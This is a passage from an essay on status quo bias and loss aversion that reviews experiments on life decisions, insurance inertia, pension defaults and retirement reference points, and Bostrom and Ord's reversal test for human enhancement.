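The figure for quitting a job is hard to believe, since a gain of 5 points would take the typical quitter from very unhappy to almost completely happy. The range is so wide that the true effect could be much smaller. The overall result for important decisions is more precise, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the coin affected happiness only by leading people to make a change. Someone whose toss came up heads for quitting might instead have confronted her boss and got better hours. If heads raised average happiness by 0.1 points in ways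 like this, the estimated effect of changing would be about 0.9 points too high.

Levitt examined several other possible biases, including nonresponse. The six-month estimate for important decisions uses 2,874 responses from about 8,000 coin tosses. Many people never answered the later surveys, and some never got the second one because the experiment ended first. People who had followed the coin were somewhat more likely to respond. That difference alone would not create a false gain in happiness, but one could appear if happy people responded more often after heads and unhappy people more often after tails. Levitt used the friends' reports to look for this pattern and found no sign of it on the important questions. However, the six-month check had friends' reports on fewer than 500 people, so he could have missed a moderate bias.

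The friends' ratings also helped to check whether people exaggerated their happiness. They showed about the same difference between those who had changed and those who had not as people's own ratings did. This supports the simple comparison between the two groups, but the sample was too small to repeat the calculation based on the coin.

The participants were mostly young, male and highly educated, and many were fans of Levitt's *Freakonomics* books and podcast. They may also have been unusually bad at making decisions, and so waited too long to leave bad situations. Levitt replies that they should then already have been happier at two months, which they were not. I don't find this convincing, because the two-month estimate is +0.6 points, with a range from about −0.4 to 1.5, and somebody who has just left a partner or a job may need longer to feel the benefit.

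### What undecided people reveal

Standard theory predicts that people who can't decide will be about equally happy, on average, whichever option they take. To see what Levitt's result adds, suppose a woman expects happiness S if she stays in her job and C if she leaves, and she gives staying a bonus of k. She is undecided when

C = S + k.

If someone torn between staying and leaving has accurate expectations, the happiness she gains by leaving equals the bonus she gave to staying. Levitt's estimate would then imply that people gave the status quo a bonus of about 2 points on important decisions. But if her expectations about leaving are too gloomy, she could gain from leaving without having given staying any bonus.

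Levitt concludes that people may be too cautious about life-changing choices. But they may favor the status quo for other reasons. They may want to avoid the misery of the first weeks after a break-up, which a survey at six months would miss. They may also be loyal to colleagues or have made a promise to a spouse. The experiment measures how much happiness undecided people forgo by not making a change, but not whether they have a good reason.

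This makes a large gain in happiness ambiguous. A man who cares deeply about keeping his family's farm will consider selling only when the farm has made him very unhappy. If he then sells because of a coin toss, his happiness may rise a great deal. A man who keeps a farm only because he wrongly expects to be miserable in town would show the same gain. Feeling better after the sale does not show that the first man was mistaken, because he never claimed that the farm made him happy.

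Two months after the toss, Levitt also asked people whether they had made the right decision and whether they would make it again. For important decisions, making the change raised the first answer by 0.46 and the second by 0.29, on scales from 0 to 1. People seem not only to have felt better after the change but also to have endorsed it. This is better evidence of a mistake than happiness alone, though people may come to endorse whatever they have done. Levitt acknowledges that someone who has been through a painful break-up may find it hard to admit that it was the wrong choice.

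The results also don't tell us much about people who have no doubts. People who love their homes are unlikely to visit a website to toss a coin about leaving them. As Levitt points out, divorce might be devastating for a typical married person even if it benefits those on the verge of it. In a press release, *Study finds people are more satisfied after quitting the status quo* (2020), Levitt recommends choosing the change whenever you can't decide. That may be reasonable advice for people who are undecided about leaving a job or a partner and mainly want to be happier, but the estimates for going back to school and having a child don't support it.

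### Losses that hurt less than expected

Kermer and colleagues used small amounts of money to test whether people overestimate how much losses will hurt. In their first experiment, some participants started with $5 and played a guessing game that left them either $4 up or $4 down. Others watched the computer play and predicted how they would have felt. Their predictions showed loss aversion, with a larger change in mood after a loss than after a gain. But the players who lost felt much better than predicted, and the winners were not significantly happier than the losers. Only about 25 people played, so the experiment may have been too small to detect a difference between winners and losers.

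The second experiment compared people's predicted feelings with their actual feelings. Each of 51 students received $5, then faced a coin toss that would win them another $5 or cost them $3. In a separate group, 16 of 21 people had refused this bet. The students expected losing $3 to affect them more than winning $5. Those who won felt about as happy as they had predicted, while those who lost felt better than they had predicted, both immediately and ten minutes later.

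The losers had expected to dwell on their disappointment, but most instead thought about the $2 they still had. One could object that they had this consolation only because the experimenters had given them the money. Kermer and her co-authors reply that the students knew about the gift when they made their predictions, and still failed to foresee how much it would console them. This is a good defence of the claim that the students made a forecasting error, but it is less clear that people would cope so easily with losing $3 of their own, let alone their savings.

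If loss aversion came from an accurate sense of one's own feelings, the people most reluctant to risk a loss should also suffer most when they lose. A review by Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) reports that people's happiness after gains and losses is unrelated to how loss-averse their choices are, which suggests that loss aversion does not track how much losses hurt.

The forecasting error extends beyond small bets. Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe studies in which people overestimated how unhappy they would be two months after a break-up, and untenured professors overestimated how unhappy they would be five years after being denied tenure. Students overestimated how happy a desirable dormitory would make them and how unhappy an undesirable one would. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), people usually know whether an event will make them feel good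 or bad, but overestimate how strongly they will feel.

Exaggerating both the losses and the gains from a change does not necessarily favour the status quo. A woman who overestimates how much she will miss her old flat may also overestimate how much she will enjoy the new one, and the two errors could cancel out. Forecasting errors keep people where they are only if people exaggerate the losses more than the gains. In their second experiment, Kermer and her colleagues found that participants did this, but people may not do it with every move.

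Kermer and her colleagues also explain why people don't simply learn from experience. People recover partly by finding consoling ways to think about a loss, often without noticing. To predict their feelings better next time, they would have to recognise that a new situation resembles an old one and remember accurately how they felt. Kermer and her colleagues suggest that people may learn if they suffer several losses of the same kind in a short time. This could be one reason List's frequent traders were less reluctant to swap.

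### Losing money by staying

Health insurance offers a test that doesn't depend on predicting feelings. If two plans cover the same treatment by the same doctors, and one costs more however ill you become, the more expensive plan is "dominated". Nobody who cares only about money and treatment has a reason to choose it. Staying in such a plan can still save the trouble of switching, but you can compare that trouble with the money lost.

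Handel (2013) studied employees of a large American firm that had made a major change to its insurance. He found substantial inertia, with some existing members staying in a plan that had become dominated by another option. *Nudging people with better information may actually hurt health insurance markets* (LSE, 2014), his account for general readers, describes data on about 8,000 employees and says people drift into poorer-value plans either because they don't reconsider their choice each year or because they find switching itself burdensome. The money lost therefore shows that something other than the plan's quality kept people in it, but not whether each of them made a mistake.

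*Sources of Consumer Inertia in the Individual Health Insurance Market* distinguishes inattention from a preference for continuity. It recommends policies to address both, including a "smart default" that would choose a new plan for each person based on their expenses in the previous year. This makes sense for people who aren't paying attention. But someone who wants to keep her plan would have to request it, and she might not notice the change in time.

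Handel also found that helping individuals choose better could make the group worse off. In insurance markets, people who expect high medical bills tend to prefer generous plans. Inertia keeps some healthier people in those plans, which can be a mistake for them, but their contributions help pay for the others. If the healthier people leave, the generous plans become more expensive, and some people who would benefit from them can no longer get them at a reasonable price. Handel estimated that reducing inertia would double the existing welfare loss from healthy and ill people sorting into different plans.

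### Showing people their own inconsistencies

Another way to identify a mistake is to ask the person who may have made it. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, had 596 Cornell students make imaginary investment choices for retirement, then showed them where their answers conflicted. Two to four weeks later, 237 of them came back and repeated the procedure.

The conflicts arose because the students saw the same investments described differently. One screen might show a 50 percent chance of reaching a second stage, which offered a 50 percent chance of a high income. Another would show a single 25 percent chance of that income. These are the same prospect under standard theory, but about 26 percent of the students' initial choices in such pairs were inconsistent.

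When a student's answers conflicted, both choices appeared on one computer screen with a question about whether the situations were different enough to justify different choices. Students who thought the choices should match could change either one, or change their minds and keep or reverse both. In a separate step for circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, students could rank the options but didn't have to.

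Among the students who attended both sessions, inconsistencies fell from 22.4 to 8.4 percent of possible cases, and circular preferences fell from 38.1 to 5.3 percent. When students changed inconsistent choices, they said in 46 percent of cases that they had made a mistake at first, and in another 38 percent that answering the questions had changed what they wanted. Benjamin and his colleagues count both answers as support for the standard rules. The second is more ambiguous, though, because the procedure may have given these students a new preference rather than uncovered an existing one.

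The students may also have been trying to please the experimenters. To check this, the computer sometimes asked about choices that were already consistent, and students changed these only 1.9 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for inconsistent ones. So they weren't changing their answers whenever the computer questioned them. A wish to look consistent could still explain the result, because students with that wish would also leave consistent answers alone. Benjamin and his colleagues admit that their wording may have hinted at an error, because it told students they had chosen one option in one question "but" a different one in another.

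Better evidence that the students were not just being agreeable is that they became more consistent with some rules but not all. Under one rule, a choice between a safe and a risky investment at age 50 should not depend on having turned down a guaranteed income at 35. Students broke this rule in 13.9 percent of possible cases at the start and 14.2 percent at the end, although the computer questioned them about it in much the same way as it did about the others.

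This exception is the part of the experiment closest to loss aversion. The guaranteed income may have become a reference point, so that students who had given it up judged later results against it. Some students may think that this comparison should matter. But Benjamin and his colleagues' model of this idea predicted that giving up the guaranteed income would make people more willing to take risks, whereas about as many choices became more cautious as became more daring. The students may have had different reasons, or the reference point may have had little effect on their choices.

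Other experiments suggest that the results depend on how researchers present the rules. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people which rules they wanted their decisions to follow, then let them reconsider any choices that broke those rules. Benjamin and colleagues report that, in an earlier version of that study, participants selected the standard rules about 85 percent of the time. When a choice conflicted with a rule they had selected, they changed the choice in 47 percent of cases, gave up the rule in 13 percent, did both in 3 percent, and left the conflict in the rest. By contrast, participants in a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky read arguments on both sides and found the argument against a central rule more convincing. Explaining a rule helps people see its appeal, but they may also infer from the explanation which answer the experimenter wants.

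### The test that is missing

No one seems to have run a comparable experiment on loss aversion, the endowment effect or defaults, even in work from 2025 and 2026. Benjamin and his colleagues list loss aversion as a topic for future research. Samuelson and Zeckhauser talked to their subjects afterwards, but did not have them revise their choices.

A study by Zhang and Abaluck (2016), which Benjamin and his colleagues describe, comes fairly close. The researchers interviewed people enrolled in Medicare Part D, the American public programme that covers prescription drugs for older people. They helped each person use the official website to find the cheapest plan, then asked whether they wanted to switch. Few did. Some said that someone else, such as a relative, had chosen their plan. Others were satisfied enough and feared that a new plan would turn out worse in some way they hadn't thought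 of.

Inattention can't explain these refusals, because the interviewers had just shown people the alternative. Most of the reasons people gave suggest trust in someone else's judgement or caution about the unknown, rather than attachment to the plan itself. But the interviewers didn't ask what people would have chosen if they had started in the cheaper plan, so we don't know whether they would have rejected the influence of their starting point.

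An experimenter could test this fairly easily by having the same student price a mug as a seller and, on another day, as a chooser between an identical mug and cash. Suppose she says $7 as a seller and $3 as a chooser. The experimenter could show her both answers and ask whether owning the mug justifies the difference. She might lower the first figure, raise the second, or keep both because the mug is hers.

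Counting how many people became consistent would not be enough, because these responses would mean different things. A student who lowers her selling price from $7 to $3 rejects the extra value she gave the mug as its owner. One who raises her $3 figure to $7 has decided that she undervalued the mug when she didn't own it. A student who keeps both figures would need to explain why, since she might care about this particular mug or just dislike selling below the shop price.

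Even a well-designed experiment of this kind would depend on the assumption, shared by many philosophers, that people judge better on reflection. In the first version of their paper, Benjamin and colleagues qualified this claim, noting that people may also change a good plan for a worse one when temptation is near. People could give up an attachment in the same way. A man who has promised himself never to sell his father's watch may change his mind when a dealer puts cash in front of him, and it isn't clear that his second decision is the better one.

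## What welfare economists infer from choices that depend on the starting point

Economists usually avoid asking which of a person's decisions is better. If Norma would choose a salad over a sandwich, they conclude that a policy that gets her a salad makes her better off. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (Bernheim, 2016), which gives this example, lists three assumptions behind the practice: people are the best judges of their own well-being, their judgements come from stable and coherent preferences, and they choose what they think will benefit them.

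Inferring what is better for people from what they choose leads to contradictory conclusions when their choices depend on the starting point. Suppose Norma can switch pension funds for free, but she keeps fund A if she starts in A and fund B if she starts in B. Her choices then imply both that A is better for her than B and that B is better for her than A. A pension company could even make its more expensive fund count as the better one for her by putting her in it first.

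### Ranking options only where choices agree

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, divide every decision into the options on offer and "ancillary conditions." These conditions are features of the situation that can affect what people choose but that the economist doesn't regard as relevant to their welfare, such as which option is the default or is labeled "status quo." They propose a cautious standard, which is roughly that one option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

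The student described earlier values a mug at $7 as a seller and at $3 as a chooser. In both roles, she prefers the mug to any amount below $3 and prefers any amount above $7 to the mug, so the mug is worth between $3 and $7 to her. If somebody takes her mug and leaves $5, Bernheim and Rangel's rule does not determine whether she has gained or lost.

The rule never overrules a person's choices, and no other rule with this property can rank more pairs of options. Its rankings are never circular, with A better than B, B better than C, and C better than A. When people choose consistently, the results are the same as in standard economics, and when the inconsistencies are small, the results are nearly the same. But the more strongly the starting point affects people's choices, the fewer pairs the rule can rank, and it can't rank Norma's two funds.

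Economists can rank more options if they leave out some of the conflicting choices, but they need a reason to exclude them. Bernheim suggests one in his later paper. Suppose Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She picks a yellow box over a red one because she remembers bananas in it, but the yellow box holds pears and the red one holds apples. Her choice of box is a mistake because she was wrong about what she would get. Bernheim calls her ranking of the fruits a direct judgement, and an economist has no objective basis for correcting it.

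The same distinction applies to attachment. An economist could disregard an owner's refusal to sell his farm if the owner wrongly expects to be miserable in town, but not if he simply cares about keeping the farm, which is a direct judgement. The owner would turn down the same offers in either case, so the economist would have to find out why.

It is also hard to decide what counts as an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether the condition would change if somebody else made the decision. A car's colour is the same whoever picks it, so it belongs to the car. The time of the choice is part of the act of choosing, so it is ancillary. They also treat the label "status quo" as ancillary, which seems right for a label on a list of imaginary investments.

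Ownership is harder to classify. A widow who has to leave the house where she brought up her children loses it whether she or an official makes the decision. Reck and Seibold argue similarly, in the supplemental appendix to their paper, that moving a reference point can change the losses people feel, so they don't treat it as merely part of how someone presents a choice. If an economist does treat ownership that way, keeping the old house and moving into an identical one count as the same option, and the widow's wish to keep her own house is excluded before the options are ranked. Bernheim and Rangel accept that economists will disagree about which features of a choice are only presentation, and think their method at least shows where they disagree.

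### People who choose the same thing either way

An employer who runs a pension plan has to pick some default, so it isn't much help to learn that a person's choices conflict. The employer also usually sees each employee under only one default, and so can't tell whose choices depend on it. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, show how much one can still learn from the totals. (The final version of their paper came out in 2020.)

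Suppose 40 percent of employees enrol when they have to sign up, and 70 percent stay enrolled when they have to opt out. The 40 percent who signed up did so against the default, so they would presumably also have stayed in if the employer had enrolled them. Likewise, the 30 percent who opted out would presumably not have signed up. If the two groups of employees are alike, then 40 percent of the workforce consistently enrols, 30 percent consistently declines, and the remaining 30 percent does whatever the default is. Among the consistent employees, the share who want the plan is

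40 / (40 + 30) = 57 percent.

This calculation rests on four assumptions:

- The employees under the two defaults don't differ in other ways. Random assignment would ensure this.
- Nobody is contrary, in the sense of enrolling only when the default is to stay out and declining only when the default is to join.
- People who would make the same choice under both defaults get what they prefer.
- The default doesn't affect which option a person prefers to end up with.

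The second assumption matters a great deal. If some employees are contrary, they inflate both the 40 percent who sign up and the 30 percent who opt out, which pulls the result towards one half. The true share of consistent employees who want the plan is then at least 57 percent. For the whole workforce, we could conclude only that at least 10 percent want the plan, because the 40 percent who signed up might include contrary employees amounting to as much as 30 percent of the workforce. Goldin and Reck point out that in such cases most people could prefer one option even though most choose the other under both defaults.

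If nobody is contrary, the share of all employees who want the plan is between 40 percent, if none of those who follow the default want it, and 70 percent, if all of them do. Assuming that they want it as often as everyone else again gives 57 percent, but there is no particular reason to expect this. If people go against a default only when it is worth the trouble, those who follow it tend to have less at stake, and they may also be more or less likely to want the plan.

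One way to estimate what default-followers want is to compare people of the same age, income and so on, and assume that within each group the default-followers want the same as the rest. Another is to make choosing easier. Suppose a simpler form raises enrolment from 40 to 45 percent when people have to sign up, and lowers it from 70 to 55 percent when they have to opt out. The share who enrol under either default has risen by 5 points, and the share who decline under either has risen by 15. Only 25 percent of the people who have started to choose for themselves (5 in 20) want the plan, compared with 57 percent of those who already did (40 in 70), so it would have been a mistake to assume that the two groups were alike.

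Goldin and Reck applied their method to the large company that Madrian and Shea had studied. In their sample, 49.1 percent of new employees enrolled when they had to sign up and 85.9 percent when they had to opt out. So 63.2 percent of employees chose consistently, and 77.7 percent of these wanted to be in the plan. The estimate for the whole workforce depends on what one assumes about the others:

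| Assumption about employees who follow the default | Share of all employees who prefer to enrol |
|---|---|
| None | 49 to 86% |
| They want the plan no more often than consistent employees do | 49 to 78% |
| They want the same as consistent employees of the same age, sex, race and pay | 75% |
| Within each such group, they follow the default because they have less at stake | 69% |

Some evidence supports the second assumption. Groups of employees who chose more consistently also wanted the plan more often. Employees earning over $50,000 were about 40 percentage points more likely to choose consistently than those earning under $20,000. Among employees who chose consistently, the higher earners were also about 41 points more likely to want the plan.

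In the groups of employees under 30 who earned less than $20,000, most of those who chose consistently seem to have preferred to stay out. This could be a mistake that the method can't detect, because it classifies an impatient person who declines under both defaults and later regrets it as someone who doesn't want a pension. But these employees may have had a good reason. Employees could keep the employer's contributions only after two years with the company, and the groups that wanted the plan least were also the most likely to leave before then. The relationship was very close, which suggests that their choices mostly reflected how long they planned to stay.

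The fourth assumption is plausible for pensions, since few people would want a pension more because their employer had made it the default. Goldin and Reck doubt that employees took the default as advice, because those who weren't enrolled automatically didn't move their contributions to the default rate. The assumption is much less plausible for homes. If the residents of two similar villages each want to stay where they are, an analyst using the method would record nearly all of them as having followed the default and conclude that their choices revealed almost nothing about what they wanted, even though they may all share a preference for keeping their own village.

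### When the feeling of loss counts and when it doesn't matter

Reck and Seibold allow for this possibility by making the value judgement explicit. In their model, a person's choices depend on ordinary benefits and on gains or losses from a reference point. Welfare is

u(x) + y + π × v(x, r),

where u(x) is the value of an amount x of some good, y is the money left for everything else, and v(x, r) is the value the person places on being above or below the reference point r. The number π is the economist's judgement. It is 1 if such gains and losses count towards welfare and 0 if they are a bias. Data on choices can't determine it, since people behave the same way in both cases.

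Many workers treat the normal retirement age announced by their government as a reference point. Suppose another year of work after 65 would be worth €3,000 to a woman, after allowing for the free time she gives up. But 65 is the normal age, and working beyond it feels like a loss that she would pay €5,000 to avoid, so she retires. If the government raises the normal age to 66, the extra year no longer feels like a loss, so she works it and gains €3,000. She gains this amount whether or not feelings of loss count towards her welfare, because she has none under either rule.

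Her colleague works until 67 under both rules. Before the reform he feels a loss for two years, and afterwards for only one. He is €5,000 better off if the feeling counts, and no better or worse off if it doesn't. Reck and Seibold call this a direct effect, because he doesn't have to do anything differently. The other kind, a behavioural effect, comes from a change in what people do.

Suppose the government instead leaves the normal age at 65 and pays the woman €4,000 to work until 66. She accepts, because her €3,000 gain from working longer plus the €4,000 payment is more than the €5,000 feeling of loss. The payment cancels out, since taxpayers lose what she gains from it. This leaves a gain of €3,000 if her reluctance was a bias, but a net loss of €2,000 if it counts toward her welfare.

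The example reflects a general result. In a broad class of models, moving a reference point either helps under both judgements or harms under both, though the size of the effect may differ. Changing a price or a subsidy can help under one judgement and harm under the other. (The result assumes that each further unit of loss matters as much as the last.)

The reference point seems to strongly influence when Germans retire. Seibold (2021), in *Reference Points for Retirement Behavior*, found that financial incentives alone couldn't explain why so many people retire at the official ages. Workers born in 1946 were roughly 30 times as likely to retire in the month they turned 65, the normal retirement age, as the pattern at nearby ages would predict. They did so even though an extra year of work raised their pension by more after 65 than before. Reck and Seibold estimate that these workers behaved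 as if working beyond 65 cost them an extra amount equal to about 46 percent of their gross wage.

They then simulated two reforms, each of which would make people retire four and a half months later on average. One raises the normal age to 66. The other raises the pension bonus for each year of work after 65 from 6 to 10.4 percent. The table shows the Reck and Seibold estimates of the total effect per worker, including the effect on the pension system's finances:

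| Reform | If reference dependence is a bias | If it counts towards welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Normal age raised to 66 | +€7,600 | +€8,700 |
| Larger bonus for working longer | +€8,200 | −€500 |

The best bonus would be about 20 percent a year under the first judgement and 8 percent under the second. The second figure is close to the rate at which the pension system breaks even when somebody retires later.

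These totals don't show who benefits. In practice, governments that raise the normal retirement age also cut pensions for people who retire before it. In a version of the simulation that includes such a cut, the pension system gains about €10,000 per worker, but the average worker loses about €2,400 if reference dependence is a bias and €1,300 if it counts toward welfare. So workers who oppose a higher retirement age aren't necessarily biased, since they may have noticed that it would leave them worse off.

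The conclusion about the retirement age also depends on what people fear losing. In the basic model, they fear losing free time. But some may work until 65 because they see anything below a normal pension as a loss, and a higher normal age would give them more to lose. Reck and Seibold estimate that 13 percent of those who retire at exactly 65 would otherwise have stopped earlier. Allowing for this leaves the gain at about €7,600 under the first judgement but cuts it to €2,700 under the second. If the share were 18 percent or more, the reform would do harm under the second judgement. The share is hard to estimate because it depends on when people would have retired if there were no normal age.

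The result would reverse if workers underrated the free time they would gain by retiring before 65, instead of overrating the free time they would lose by working past it. They would still cluster at 65, but they would already be working too long, and a higher normal retirement age would make them work even longer. Reck and Seibold think fear of loss better explains German retirement, partly because unusually few people retire after 65, as if those who would have worked longer had stopped early.

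The result is most useful where a government can easily move the reference point, for example by announcing a different normal retirement age, though few people would accept 80 as normal. An announcement would not change the reference point of a family who have lived on the same farm for three generations. They would have to be moved or paid, and then it matters a great deal whether their sense of loss counts toward welfare.

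### Whether there is a true preference to find

Goldin and Reck assume that each person prefers one of the options, even people who always follow the default. When Reck and Seibold treat reference dependence as a bias, they assume that there is something the person would choose without it, though they concede that such choices would be hard to observe directly. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object to this approach. Economists often treat departures from the rules of rational choice as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have preferred if they had reasoned correctly. The three economists argue that this implicitly treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell.

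With better reasoning, the student might see that her two figures for the mug conflict, but not which one to change. If she simply likes the mug more once she has it, she hasn't made a logical or factual error. There may be no figure that she had in mind all along and failed to report.

Bernheim shares some of this doubt. He thinks it likely that people weigh the many aspects of an experience only when they have to make a choice or answer a question, and that they may do so differently on different occasions. He still thinks economists can compare options where the choices agree. The rule he developed with Rangel doesn't require a hidden preference, because it treats the choices themselves as a guide. The objection therefore applies more to attempts to settle the cases the rule leaves undecided.

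*The Econ within or the Econ above* defends the search for corrected preferences, arguing that it doesn't need an inner agent if rationality means having attitudes that fit together rather than reasoning in a certain way. This seems right for people who want their choices to fit together, as many of the Cornell students did when they saw their own inconsistencies. However, the student could make her prices fit together at $3, $7 or any figure in between. According to *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, the approaches differ mainly in whether they start from the principle that a person's good doesn't depend on context or the principle that consumers are sovereign. If her choices change with the context, it is hard to see how an economist could fully respect both principles.

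Robert Sugden goes further and gives up the aim of satisfying corrected preferences. Collins's *Robert Sugden's The Community of Advantage* reviews the book in which Sugden proposes to replace utilitarianism with contractarianism as the basis of economics. Contractarianism judges arrangements by whether the people concerned could agree to them. On this view, policy should give people the opportunity to get what they themselves want at the time, whether or not their wants are consistent. The student may refuse $5 for her mug today and accept $4 tomorrow, and economists don't need to decide which choice was the mistake.

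This approach protects attachments well, because owners don't have to justify keeping what they have. But it gives little guidance on defaults. Changing a pension default leaves employees' opportunities formally the same, but their savings may be very different a year later. People who drift into a needlessly expensive health plan also always had the opportunity to leave it.

The approach has clearer implications when a government wants to take something away. If the owners have to agree, their compensation depends on the price at which they would sell, not the lower price they would have paid to buy. The residents of the German mining town would then have had to receive enough to make them willing to leave, even if they were reluctant partly because they overestimated how much they would miss the place.

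## Whether rationality requires indifference to the status quo

Under Sugden's approach, people can keep what they have without giving a reason. Other writers think a rational person should be able to give one, because if two options are equally good, it shouldn't matter which is already in place.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, offer a way to decide when to ask for an explanation. Their main example is a proposal to raise human intelligence by genetic engineering. They assume that the method is safe and affordable, and ask only whether the long-term consequences would be good. Critics had feared that cleverer people would get bored more easily, compete harder or invent worse weapons. Some doubted that anyone would benefit if everybody became cleverer together. Nobody can forecast such effects reliably, so both sides have to depend on intuition, which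 may favour whatever already exists. (It may also favour whatever is new, as the critics could reply.)

"The Reversal Test" suggests asking critics of raising human intelligence whether it would be good to lower it instead. Most would say no. They would then be claiming that the present level is a local optimum, meaning that a small step in either direction makes things worse. If we graph intelligence against how good its consequences are, and the curve is hilly, only the hilltops are local optima. From almost every other point, a small step one way leads up. It would therefore be quite a coincidence if the present level of human intelligence were a local optimum.

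Bostrom and Ord argue that anyone who thinks it would be bad to change a quantity in either direction has to explain why changing it can't improve matters. Without such an explanation, they say, we have reason to suspect status quo bias, which they define as an irrational preference for the status quo.

Nebel describes the test as a fallible guide and points out that failing it is neither necessary nor sufficient for having the bias. A person may have a good reason they can't put into words, and someone who readily gives a reason may have made it up afterwards.

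People can also pass the test by accepting a change in one direction. Michael Sandel, a philosopher who opposes genetic enhancement, seems to think that parents already control their children's lives too much, so he can consistently oppose more control and welcome less. The position of the US President's Council on Bioethics was harder to defend. The council worried that much longer lives might be worth less to the people living them, but it did not want shorter lives either, and it denied that the present lifespan was ideal. Bostrom and Ord think it should have given an argument for holding these views together.

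The reversal test can be useful even where the main worry is inequality. Suppose only the rich could afford to become cleverer. Somebody who opposes this for the sake of equality should consider whether the world would improve if the rich suffered slight brain damage. If not, they need to explain why the present intelligence of the rich is about right. Bostrom and Ord note, however, that for a person of average welfare, a change in either direction increases inequality, so that person's present welfare is a local optimum as far as equality is concerned.

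### How much of a coincidence?

The strength of the reversal test depends on how the quantity reached its current value. A woman who has spent a winter adjusting her thermostat will object to both 18 and 22 degrees, but that is no reason to suspect her of bias, because she settled on 20 by trying the alternatives.

Bostrom and Ord accept that evolution gives us a reason to favour the status quo for some biological traits. The ratio of heart size to body size is probably close to its best value, since natural selection would have removed much worse ones. They don't think the same is true of intelligence. Modern life requires far more abstract reasoning than life on the savanna did. Larger brains need more food, which is now easy to get, and caesarean sections have made large heads less dangerous at birth. The right combination of genes may also never have arisen. And natural selection favours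 traits that help people reproduce, whether or not those traits make anyone's life better.

These replies are good when applied to intelligence but weaker when applied to customs and institutions that many people have adjusted over generations with their own welfare in mind, though those people may have cared mostly about their own group.

In *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, Janhonen defends reluctance to change on evolutionary grounds. When people don't understand the indirect effects of a change, it is usually safer to leave things alone, and he thinks unease about breaking with convention evolved for this reason. Somebody who can't say why they oppose a change may therefore still be responding to something real. He finds it unclear whether the people who trust this unease or those who want to override it should have to provide the evidence.

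The objections about intelligence also apply to this argument. A general unease about novelty may have served our ancestors well and still be a poor guide to gene therapy or pension funds. Janhonen partly accepts this, saying that the value of the feeling depends on context. He also thinks the feeling favours slow change over rapid change, which gives people a reason to take small steps and watch the results rather than avoid change altogether.

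His better point is that quantities in a society depend on each other. Builders make doors to suit people's height, and teachers write lessons to suit children's ability. When many things have adapted to the present value of a quantity, changing that quantity alone in either direction is likely to do some harm. Local optima may therefore be more common than the picture of a hilly landscape suggests, at least until the other things adapt.

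Clarke (2020), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, also disputes the account of the burden of proof and argues that the test needs modifying. He notes that many philosophers have used the test to support charges of status quo bias. Such a charge is hard to justify if they have found only that someone has no explanation ready.

The test also applies only to quantities that can go up or down, such as intelligence, lifespan or a tax rate. A widow's house is not such a quantity. Bostrom and Ord are concerned with people who judge a state of affairs better for everyone because it is the one we have. They did not mean the test to show that personal attachments are irrational. They suggest that students in the mug experiments may have grown fond of their mugs, which they regard as a matter of liking rather than an error.

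They think fondness is less likely to explain the results of a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. Both groups chose among the same six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred what they had and 5.7 percent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that the other group had. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3 percent preferred to keep it and 5.8 percent preferred the more reliable kind. Few people are fond of power cuts, but some of these customers may have adapted to them, for example by buying a generator.

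### Ordinary reasons to stay put

The easiest way to pass the reversal test is to show that changing is expensive. Someone who opposes both an increase and a decrease for this reason doesn't have to claim that the current value is best. In Bostrom and Ord's example, making everyone four inches taller would have no obvious benefit, and people would need new clothes, vehicles and buildings. Making everyone four inches shorter would cause similar problems.

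However, a society bears most of these costs once, while the benefits can last indefinitely. A reform that costs 100 and then yields 5 a year breaks even after 20 years. That is a short time for a country, but a man of 85 who is thinking of moving house may not live that long, so a cost that gives him a good reason to stay can be a poor reason for a government to reject a reform.

The double reversal test is meant to account for such disadvantages. Suppose a poison enters the water supply and will cause mild brain damage, and a permanent gene therapy can raise intelligence just enough to compensate. Most people would use it. Years later the poison is about to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than they were at the start. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that it would also be good to use the therapy if there had never been any poison, since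 the result is the same. The argument is strong, though people may partly be reacting to the idea of poisoning a water supply. The test would be fairer if they could reverse the therapy with a harmless pill.

Uncertainty is another common reason for keeping the status quo. Bostrom and Ord reply that it can also favour change, because an unfamiliar option may turn out better than expected as well as worse. They imagine a tribe of Australopithecus, early relatives of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could have listed plenty of dangers but could hardly have foreseen music or medicine. Uncertainty favours the status quo only if the possible losses, weighted by their probability, exceed the possible gains. This is often true of decisions that can't be undone, but less often of reversible ones, such as buying a computer that can be returned within 30 days.

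Some opponents of enhancement might instead hold that we should benefit only people who already exist or will exist whatever we do. On this view, the good lives of cleverer future children give us no reason to create them. Bostrom and Ord reply that hardly anyone would think it harmless to select embryos for severe mental disability. If that would be bad because of its effects on people already alive, the same people might benefit from a more capable younger generation, which could cure their diseases and look after them in old age.

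Even someone who weighs uncertain options perfectly can end up permanently avoiding a good one. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) models a person who repeatedly chooses between taking a risk and avoiding it, and who learns about the risk only by taking it. The best strategy is either to avoid the risk from the start or to experiment for a while and stop if the results look bad enough. Once the person stops, they get no new information, so they have no reason to start again. Someone who twice fell ill after eating at a new restaurant may avoid it for life, even if the cook left the following week. This will look irrational to an observer who knows about the new cook, but the diner made the best use of what they knew.

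The effort of deciding is also a reason to keep the status quo. Nebel's cyclist, for example, takes the same route every day to avoid planning a new one. Gilboa and Wang's *Rational status quo* (2019) studies people who stick with a choice without explicitly reconsidering it. It gives conditions under which such a person behaves just like someone who has several theories, one of which is that their current choice is the best, and who stays put as long as that theory is ahead. Saving effort can justify not looking at the alternatives, but it can't justify refusing one after somebody else has done the work, as the interviewers did for the Medicare patients.

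### A majority that votes against its own gain

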